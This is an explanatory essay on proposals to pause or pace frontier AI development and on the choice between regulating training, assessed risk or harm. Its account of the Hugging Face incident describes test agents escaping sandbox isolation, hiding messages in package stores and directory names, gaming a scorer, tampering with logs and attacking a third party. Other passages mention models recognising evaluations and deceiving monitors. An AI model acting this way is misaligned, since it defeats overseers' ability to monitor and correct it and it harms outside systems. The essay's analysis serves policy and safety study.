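# Regulating How AI Is Developed or What It Leads To: Whether a Pause on Frontier Research Can Reduce Catastrophic Risk

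## What a pause is and how it came to be proposed

A pause on frontier AI is a period in which developers do not make the most capable AI models more capable. Campaigners made the first well-known proposal for one in 2023. The main aim of such proposals is to lower the risk of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI systems or someone uses AI to kill on a very large scale. By autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were also arguing for a slower advance, although the most prominent of them opposed a complete stop.

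Most of these proposals restrict how companies build AI, by limiting training runs, computing power or the use of AI to build more AI. They do not limit how dangerous a finished model may be, or make a company pay for the harm its model does. A rule on development can delay a dangerous model without making it any safer, so whether the delay helps depends on what people do with the time.

A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The term includes models that a company has built but not released.

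### How companies build a frontier model

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. They feed it enormous quantities of text and code, and the network repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. Pretraining a frontier model can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months.

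A pretrained model has learned a great deal but does not reliably do what a user asks. Later training changes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks now include long programming tasks in which the model works as an *agent*, running commands and using software tools over many steps without supervision. The grader is often another program, and a model can learn to get high scores from it without doing the task.

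Next the company uses the model internally, sometimes well before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that line counts almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up a small training program by rewriting it. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude remained much weaker at choosing which problems to work on.

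Release is the last stage, when the company sells access to the model or publishes its weights for anyone to download. A rule that applies only at release does not cover the earlier stages, including the internal use of a model to help build its successor. If AI systems came to build their successors entirely without people, the result would be *recursive self-improvement*, the prospect that prompted most of the 2026 proposals.

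Every stage uses *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. Engineers usually measure it by counting arithmetic operations. The chips used for training also run experiments, serve customers and power the agents that write the company's code, so a limit on training runs alone would leave a good deal of compute free for other research.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large and hard-to-reverse harm. One such harm is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Another is mass-casualty misuse, such as a small group making a biological weapon with a model's help. Job losses and fraud are also serious, but they are not the main reasons people give for a pause.

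### What a rule can bind

A *process rule* governs how developers build AI. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed a simple one, that no laboratory train systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A laboratory that continued such training would have broken the rule even if the resulting model had proved harmless.

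An *outcome rule* limits a result. OpenAI has set one for itself in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for dangerous abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company commits to delaying deployment or adding safeguards if it assesses a model's risk as unacceptable. OpenAI may use any training method as long as it assesses the model's risk as acceptable.

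A *ban on an end goal* forbids a specified kind of system, however it is built. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its more than 134,000 signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

### Why people confuse a pause with pacing

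A *pause* holds frontier AI capabilities at their current level, while *pacing* slows their advance to a chosen speed without stopping it. Both the press and AI companies blur this distinction.

One reason is that some proposals cover both. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Fortune (2026) reported this as "urging an industrywide pause", leaving out "slow" and "option". Seven weeks later, more than a thousand AI company employees asked for tools to slow development in future, but Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's readers that they wanted the pace slowed.

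The other reason is that completely stopping one activity may only slow development as a whole. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI titled its announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By the definitions above, this was pacing at most, because the company held back part of one stage of development and did not commit to a particular speed.

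### From the 2023 letter to the break-in at Hugging Face

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its letter on 22 March 2023. The letter said that the six-month pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that much would continue, including most AI research and the use of products already on the market.

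More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. The letter included no way to check whether any had, and critics doubted from the start that a six-month pause would achieve much.

AI models kept becoming more capable. Anthropic reports that its best model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that a successor two years later could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. This progress led Favaro and Clark to ask in June 2026 what happens if AI takes over the work of improving AI. They thought it would be good to have the option to slow down, so that society and research on *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) could catch up.

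They attached heavy conditions. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to check on the others. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A single laboratory could pause at once, but they thought this would mostly hand the lead to someone else. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but it was not offering to go first. CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reported that the company had filed for a stock market listing earlier the same week, which gave it a financial interest in how powerful its models appeared.

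The next month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and should have had no contact with the other agents.

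Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* traces how the seal failed. The agents could reach an internal store of software packages, and in May some began leaving notes there for other agents. OpenAI took the compromised system offline and rebuilt it in early July. On 8 July, agents began writing messages in its directory names instead. Over the next several days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

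The agents were trying to get a good score. Many treated their tasks as impossible and looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reported that they had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get it past the scorer, partly by tampering with logs. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the models had concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. The outside investigators instead linked the attack to the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system.

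For that investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent only six days in total at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to analyze it. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

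People drew very different lessons from the attack. Ajeya Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objecting to talk of "rogue" models. In her view, the system had a faulty reward function and was doing a task that people had directed it to do and given it the access for. For the design of a pause, when the attack happened matters more than whether the models are called "rogue". It took place during internal testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. A halt to new training runs would not have prevented it either, because the models already existed.

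### The industry's turn towards pacing

In July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow everyone together. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. The statement had 1,171 signatories at first and more than 1,300 by the time SmarterX published *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*.

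The 1,300 signatures show how many people inside the industry wanted there to be a way to slow down, but they are little evidence of how many would use it now. The Decoder reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and perhaps more harmful than helpful. He signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

Individual leaders soon went further. On 9 September, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought laboratories might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable and AI did more of the research. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive published the fullest case so far, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

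Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later systems. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

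Two developments had persuaded him that the time was now needed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. And in the Hugging Face incident he had seen a swarm of misaligned agents that could have been catastrophic had they been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and the essay's opening argument gives no calculation to support it.

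His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

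Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, while President Trump and the Chinese leadership were dismissive. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk's support was more limited than it sounded. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he expected research to continue at its usual speed while companies withheld new capabilities from the public. That would neither pause nor slow the frontier, because the frontier includes unreleased models.

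The companies also did not say what speed would be slow enough. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking "adequate time" to align and safeguard models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly aims for safety to keep pace with capabilities. Neither phrase specifies a speed that an inspector could check. In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The same essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

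### What a judge of any pause must ask

A proposal can borrow its language from any of these documents and still leave practical questions open, starting with what the rule should regulate: how companies develop AI, the assessed risk of the finished model, or the harm that follows. A rule on development must specify which activities stop and which may continue, in terms that fit the stages of training and internal use. No one can estimate the delay until those terms are set. A six-month pause may delay dangerous capabilities by less than six months, because research that remains legal may make up part of the time.

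Anyone proposing a pause must explain how the delay would lower the risk. Amodei's old question about the use of extra time applies to every proposal, and an answer has to name the work that would get done and the danger it would reduce. Delay can also do harm, so anyone assessing a proposal must ask when a pause would raise the risk instead. That depends largely on which companies and countries do not take part, and on how much of the frontier they could reach while others wait. The remaining questions are what condition would end the pause, who would decide that it had been met, and how quickly development could resume.

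## Deciding whether to regulate training, the finished model or the harm

Regulators in other industries have long had to choose between controlling how firms work and controlling what results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a standard account of this choice, describes three approaches. A regulator can prescribe a method, such as requiring every power station to fit a particular filter. It can set a performance standard, such as a maximum level of soot, and leave the method to the firm. It can also require each firm to work out what could go wrong, write a plan to prevent it and keep records for inspectors, as many countries do for food safety.

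Prescribing a method works best when firms are similar and the regulator knows a safe method. A performance standard works only if the regulator can measure the result early enough to act on it. Requiring firms to plan suits industries where firms differ and results are hard to measure, because those firms know far more about the hazards than the regulator does. However, a firm can write a good plan and ignore it.

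Frontier AI doesn't fit this scheme well. The United States has only five to ten companies at the frontier (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*), and they copy one another's techniques quickly. Those conditions would normally favour prescribing a method, but nobody has found one that reliably makes a very capable model safe, so a regulator has no equivalent of the filter to require. Process rules for frontier AI therefore mostly restrict how much companies develop, or how fast.

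### What a failure rate for AI would require

Aviation is the usual example of a performance standard that works, and in June 2026 Amodei proposed it as a template for regulating AI. He wanted frontier models to undergo technical testing "like airplanes", with the government able to block or reverse the release of any that failed (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

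The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The figure appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so manufacturers cannot confirm the rate with test flights. Engineers instead calculate it by listing the ways a system can fail, measuring how often each part breaks down, and combining the rates, accounting for failures that share a cause. They have corrected the list over decades of accident investigations.

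To produce a comparable figure for a frontier model, evaluators would likewise need a nearly complete list of the ways the model could cause a catastrophe. They would also need a failure rate for each safeguard, such as the share of sabotage attempts that a monitoring system misses, and an estimate of how often safeguards fail together. A model that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive another of the same design, so multiplying their individual failure rates would understate the risk.

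The tests would also have to predict how a model behaves outside them. Unlike an aircraft part, a capable model may recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour to pass, as David Janků warned in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay for the Centre for Future Generations. There is also little time to collect the data, because a frontier model may have a successor within months, while an aircraft design stays in service for decades.

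### The argument for process rules

Supporters of rules on how AI is developed argue that nobody can correct a catastrophe afterwards, that the danger begins during training and internal use, and that no accepted method can show a dangerously capable model to be safe. They conclude that regulators should limit what goes into a model, because regulators can observe it. Each of these premises is at least partly right, but they do not all support the same kind of rule.

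No court could award damages after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. After a smaller disaster, survivors could sue, but the damages might far exceed everything the company owned. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs its shareholders nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no further reason to prevent it. Fear of lawsuits does make companies take more care in advance, and hacking incidents such as the one at Hugging Face give courts and insurers some practice. Amodei wants to add regulation to existing liability, so that obeying the new rules would not shield a company from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

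Because a catastrophe is irreversible, there is good reason to act before the harm occurs. This is not a reason to prefer process rules to outcome rules, because an outcome rule that limits a model's assessed risk would also apply before any harm.

The evidence that danger begins before release is strong. The attack on Hugging Face took place during internal testing. Janků pointed out that an unreleased model can leak or be stolen, even if its developer has judged it too dangerous to release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are also hardest for a developer to detect. But an outcome rule can apply inside a company too. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Before training,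 however, there is no model to test, so an assessor has to forecast what the run will produce, while an inspector enforcing a compute limit only has to know how large it will be.

Most of the argument rests on the claim that nobody can show a dangerously capable model to be safe. The usual way to try is with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that researchers do not know, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for such a model. The AI researcher David Krueger similarly writes in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that no set of tests could establish that a model will not "go rogue". Supporters of safety cases accept much of this. One reader replied to Krueger that the uncertainty is a good argument for demanding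 high standards, and asked what developers could achieve if they put half their resources into building strong safety cases.

If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, an outcome rule requiring developers to show it would block every such model, making it stricter than most compute limits. To prefer a process rule, one must also believe that regulators would approve weak safety cases under pressure. Westover believes they would, because he expects great pressure to continue development and assessments confusing enough for that pressure to affect decisions. Mowshowitz offers a small piece of evidence. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, a California transparency law, alongside its own safety policy. He takes this to mean that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. The drafter of a process rule should make the argument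 about regulators openly, since it concerns the weakness of institutions more than the nature of AI.

Hardware is the easiest input to observe. Krueger notes that data centres are easy to spot. The AI Futures Project adds that an auditor can verify a compute allocation, and that a cap applies to all frontier companies equally. Investigators could establish that an official took a bribe to overlook hidden computing, but they would find it much harder to prove that an assessor's judgement of risk was biased.

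Compute thresholds have been part of the law for some time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes how the United States and the European Union made large training runs trigger duties to report, evaluate capabilities and monitor incidents. But counting the compute in a training run is harder than counting chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that generates synthetic training data, or the repeated part of a run that crashes and restarts. They also imagine a large model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. Should the law cover the new model? A legislature can answer such questions, but the answers may differ between states, and companies have reason to stay just under any threshold.

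Some process rules do not limit compute. A waiting period, for example, sets a minimum time before a company can use a finished model to develop more capable ones. To enforce it, auditors would have to look at what the model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. Inspectors can therefore observe inputs more easily when a rule concerns hardware than when it concerns what people do with the hardware.

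Together, the premises make a good case for process rules as long as nobody can measure risk reliably, but not for keeping those rules permanently.

### The case against limiting inputs

The most common objection to regulating training is that inputs are a poor guide to danger. The best-known example is SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Critics expected computing to become cheaper until ordinary models crossed that line, so an amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Developers of covered models would have had to file safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and critical harm followed, the state attorney general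 could have sought damages.

SB 1047 would have imposed duties concerning planning and harm on developers of models above a compute threshold, without pausing development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

In the same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1 outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding without the huge increase in training compute that many people had predicted. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in both subjects and almost certainly fell below California's threshold. Rivals soon adopted the approach. Training after the pretraining stage had once taken about 1% of a model's training compute;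 by 2025, outside observers estimated that it took 10% to 20%. o1 also performed better when it had more compute for answering each question, which training thresholds do not count.

This history is a problem for any rule that uses training compute to sort dangerous models from harmless ones. It is less of a problem for a cap on all the compute a company devotes to research, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning use chips too. A company can still find more efficient algorithms under such a cap, but it cannot get around the cap by moving compute from one stage of development to another.

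A threshold also goes out of date. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces a complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, when current frontier models take about 10²⁷. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far behind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would occupy regulators who are already short of expertise and burden companies doing harmless work.

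Other objections come from people who want to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project concedes that holding research compute to a constant percentage would gain most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability. It would rather have the time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. The group makes an exception for companies that cannot prevent theft, because a longer period with weaker models leaves less for rivals to steal.

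A compute cap also gives companies no reason to choose safer methods. Suppose one company switches to an algorithm that is much safer but ten times less efficient. It would fall behind a careless rival with the same compute allowance. A risk ceiling would reward the switch, because the company's assessed risk would fall and it might be allowed to proceed. A general slowdown also does not deal well with a specific fault. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself, the company should first take that model out of use.

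Some safety research needs a great deal of compute, and so does monitoring AI agents. A crude cap on compute would restrict this work along with everything else. Exemptions could protect it, but an inspector would then have to judge whether a project was really about safety, and the cap would lose some of the simplicity that makes limiting inputs attractive.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project called a ceiling on risk its best guess at the ideal form of regulation. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate how much existential risk the company's operations would create over a stated future period. A weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a limit, such as 1% per month.

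The group derived the 1% from illustrative figures. It defined the *takeoff period* as the time between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly all mental work. It supposed that this period would last a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation by safety case might reduce the chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that averages roughly 1% per month.

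The group itself calls this limit enormously high. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% per month is about 14,000 times aviation's hourly limit, and for a far worse event. The group based the limit on what it thinks one country could achieve while a rival keeps going, not on what anyone should find acceptable.

The 75% and the 40% are also judgements rather than measurements, and competent assessors could reach very different figures. They would have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A definition based on deaths, such as a billion people killed, would be clear but could be met too late for any government to act. Earlier signs, such as a company's chief executive losing the ability to switch off its data centre, are harder to agree on.

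The AI Futures Project acknowledged other weaknesses in a monthly risk ceiling. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. The ceiling would reward precautions that work immediately, but might do little for research whose benefits come years later. A government could use a subjective standard to punish a company it disliked. So the group suggested beginning with simpler process rules and moving to a risk ceiling once competent assessors existed.

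### Whether regulators should block models they judge dangerous

By autumn many people in the industry favoured a version of this idea without the numerical ceiling. Before using a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model would neither cause harm nor escape control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would stop development until it had dealt with their concerns. On 30 November 2026 Alek Westover argued on the AI Futures Project's own blog that this was currently the wrong way to slow down.

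Westover begins with a thought experiment that concedes as much as possible to his opponents. Regulators have a magic box that always correctly predicts whether using a given model in a given way would cause direct harm. He thinks a government that blocked those uses, but did nothing else to slow development, would still be making a mistake. A thief could steal the model, or the recipe for it, and use it without the safeguards. Other countries would have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now would be a credible signal because it requires a sacrifice. Companies might also avoid releasing models, or testing them on risky tasks, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

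He compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes slower than expected.

The thought experiment is a good argument against a narrow rule about deployment, but a weaker one against the AI Futures Project's ceiling, which would apply to a company's whole operation and could in principle include the risk of theft. Westover himself asks for that kind of broad assessment. His point about credibility is harder to answer, because it applies to any promise to stop when conditions get worse.

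No such box exists, and Westover thinks this makes matters much worse because auditors would have no settled standard for a good safety case. He expects complicated and disputed judgements, unequal treatment of companies, and approval of dangerous models. He also lists the risk that safety cases could delay development for too long and let an adversary get ahead. The same law could lead to either problem, depending on who bears the burden of proof. For now, he would prefer simple restrictions on using AI for AI research while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

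Amodei published his own proposal on the same day. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists its principles as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. For pacing, Amodei considered capping the compute that companies use to advance capabilities, but preferred to have regulators block models. According to Hot Air's summary, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and corresponding safety and security requirements. The agency could then stop a company from training or using a model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

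The preference follows from a belief Amodei sets out at the start of his essay. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, two models may take the same compute to train even though one is far more dangerous than the other, and a regulator who looks only at compute will treat them alike.

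His plan avoids part of Westover's objection because the agency would not need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It would check how capable the model is and whether the required safeguards are in place, and evaluators can partly determine both. But somebody must still decide which safeguards are sufficient at each level of capability, and nobody has the science to settle that for the most capable models. Officials would therefore face the uncertainty when writing the standard rather than when deciding on each model. This is some improvement, since they would write the standard in advance, in public, and for all companies.

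Critics doubted that the plan would have much effect. Mowshowitz saw no obvious way to write risk-report requirements that a determined company could not game. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

The two sides are closer than the title of Westover's post suggests. Amodei's plan also includes a process rule (a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first), and Westover accepts that risk assessment should help determine the pace. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would combine the approaches differently, by setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded a threshold, policy would encourage it to move people and compute into other work,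 such as serving customers and building applications.

A process rule and a blocking rule differ in what happens when assessors cannot tell whether a model is safe. A process rule keeps development slow. A blocking rule stops the model if the company must show that it is safe, but lets it through if the agency must show that it is dangerous. A drafter who prefers to block models on assessed risk should therefore specify in the law who bears the burden of proof, because this will decide most cases involving the most capable models until the science of assessing them improves.

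### Banning superintelligence

A ban on an end goal seems to avoid the dispute. It would leave ordinary AI development alone, and companies could not get around it with a new training technique, because it would apply to the resulting system however they built it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes a summary of the bill, which covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". It also covers systems that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

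Both parts of the definition are hard to apply. Human performance varies enormously between people and between tasks, and AI performance also varies enormously. UA.News mentions reports that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859, yet in June Claude was still much weaker than Anthropic's researchers at choosing what to work on. A court could find that current models already match human cognitive performance, or that no model will until it surpasses people at everything. Nobody can directly test the ability to overthrow a government, so experts would have to infer it from lesser abilities, and they would disagree about the inference.

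A further problem is that a developer may learn that a system is superintelligent only after training it. To prevent such a system from being built, a regulator has to stop development at an earlier, more recognisable point, which requires a process rule or a capability threshold. The Sanders–Casar bill reflects this difficulty, since it would also pause advanced AI development until the government had comprehensive regulations in place.

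OpenAI prefers a movable limit to a permanent ban. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A company would have to prove it was protected against the risks of one tier before moving to the next. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Even if they all used the same method, perplexity would measure only skill at prediction, so a regulator would still have to work out how dangerous a model with a given score was.

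Such difficulties lead Krueger to a more radical conclusion, that stopping AI is easier than regulating it. He deliberately sets politics aside and argues that a stop is the easiest way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, given that the United States and China would each have to trust the other to comply. He has in mind a treaty to dismantle the AI chip supply chain, under which inspectors would not need to define superintelligence or judge any particular model.

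Krueger argues that if a treaty allowed some AI work to continue, inspectors would have to know what every large collection of chips was doing. A list of permitted uses might allow existing models to run but forbid further training. Developers could still make a fixed model more powerful by building better tools around it, and could split a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests. If the permitted uses changed over time, the two governments would have to keep agreeing on standards, and each would favour tests that suited its own models.

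He also worries about how quickly a country could break the agreement. With the chips and models still in place, it could adapt an existing model in days or less. If it first had to rebuild the chip industry, the other side would probably have years to respond without going to war.

The reader who defended safety cases thought Krueger had it backwards, because safety testing keeps development in the hands of companies that others can watch, whereas a ban would leave it to rogue groups and secret projects. The reader also thought the two governments were far more likely to agree on safety standards than on giving up advanced chips. Krueger is more convincing on verification, since it is easier to check that factories don't exist than that they aren't being misused. But his treaty is simple because it would forbid so much, and by setting politics aside he leaves out its biggest drawback, which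 is that governments would be giving up chips they also want for medicine, industry and defence.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest making the law apply to companies instead of looking for a better definition of a dangerous model. The law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. Its duties would concern how the company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders. The United States has long regulated banks and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

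This design handles the o1 problem well, because OpenAI's research budget would have brought the company under the law whether its next advance came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a method nobody had thought of. The design also suits the kind of required planning that Coglianese and Lazer described, since inspectors would examine a company's procedures instead of waiting for a measurable result. The law would automatically cover internal models.

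Spending is still an imperfect proxy for risk. A small group could download an open model and remove its safety training, which Janků noted could cost as little as $200, and no rule aimed at large companies would cover it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects instead that heavy regulation would stifle new companies and protect incumbents such as Anthropic. A high spending threshold partly meets that objection, since it exempts small companies until they grow. Some drafts combine several tests. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Because developers must also meet the revenue or spending test, the low compute threshold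 that Hot Air's critic attacked would apply to far fewer of them.

A rule about which companies the law covers leaves open what those companies must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their structure is compatible with anything from light to stringent requirements. Congress could attach to it a compute cap, a risk ceiling, or only a duty to publish safety plans.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require audits and assessments from AI developers depending on their revenue and resources, according to WLRN. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess the companies' practices and their response to risks. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties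 on companies that did not comply.

Much would depend on how officials and courts read "imminent". Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI criticised a draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October because it would have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more than that. The word suits an emergency, such as a group of agents that has already escaped its developer's control, but it is a poor fit for gradual dangers. If AI takes over a little more of AI research each month, officials may never be able to show that catastrophe is imminent, and the power to suspend development would go unused while the danger grew.

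## Writing down what stops and what may continue

Inspectors can enforce a pause only if the rule limits something they can count or date, such as arithmetic operations, chips or the age of a model. Drafters also have to say which activities stay legal. Companies will move staff and chips into those activities, so drafters should work out in advance how much progress companies could still make there.

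In March 2026, Leicht dismissed "pausing AI" as "bad policy and worse politics" in *Threading the Needle*, his newsletter on AI politics. By November, his *Putting Pacing Into Practice* was sorting ways to slow AI into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. A cap on compute is an input limit. Amodei's proposed power to block models that lack the required safeguards would be a safety gate, and a minimum wait before a company uses a new model for research would be a speed limit. Input limits are usually the easiest to check, but they are also easy to game, because a company can often get the same result from an input the law does not count.

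| Design | What it limits | What an inspector must see | What stays legal | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Operations used to train one model | Chip logs and records of each training run | Smaller runs; any use of existing models | Better algorithms; compute spent while answering |
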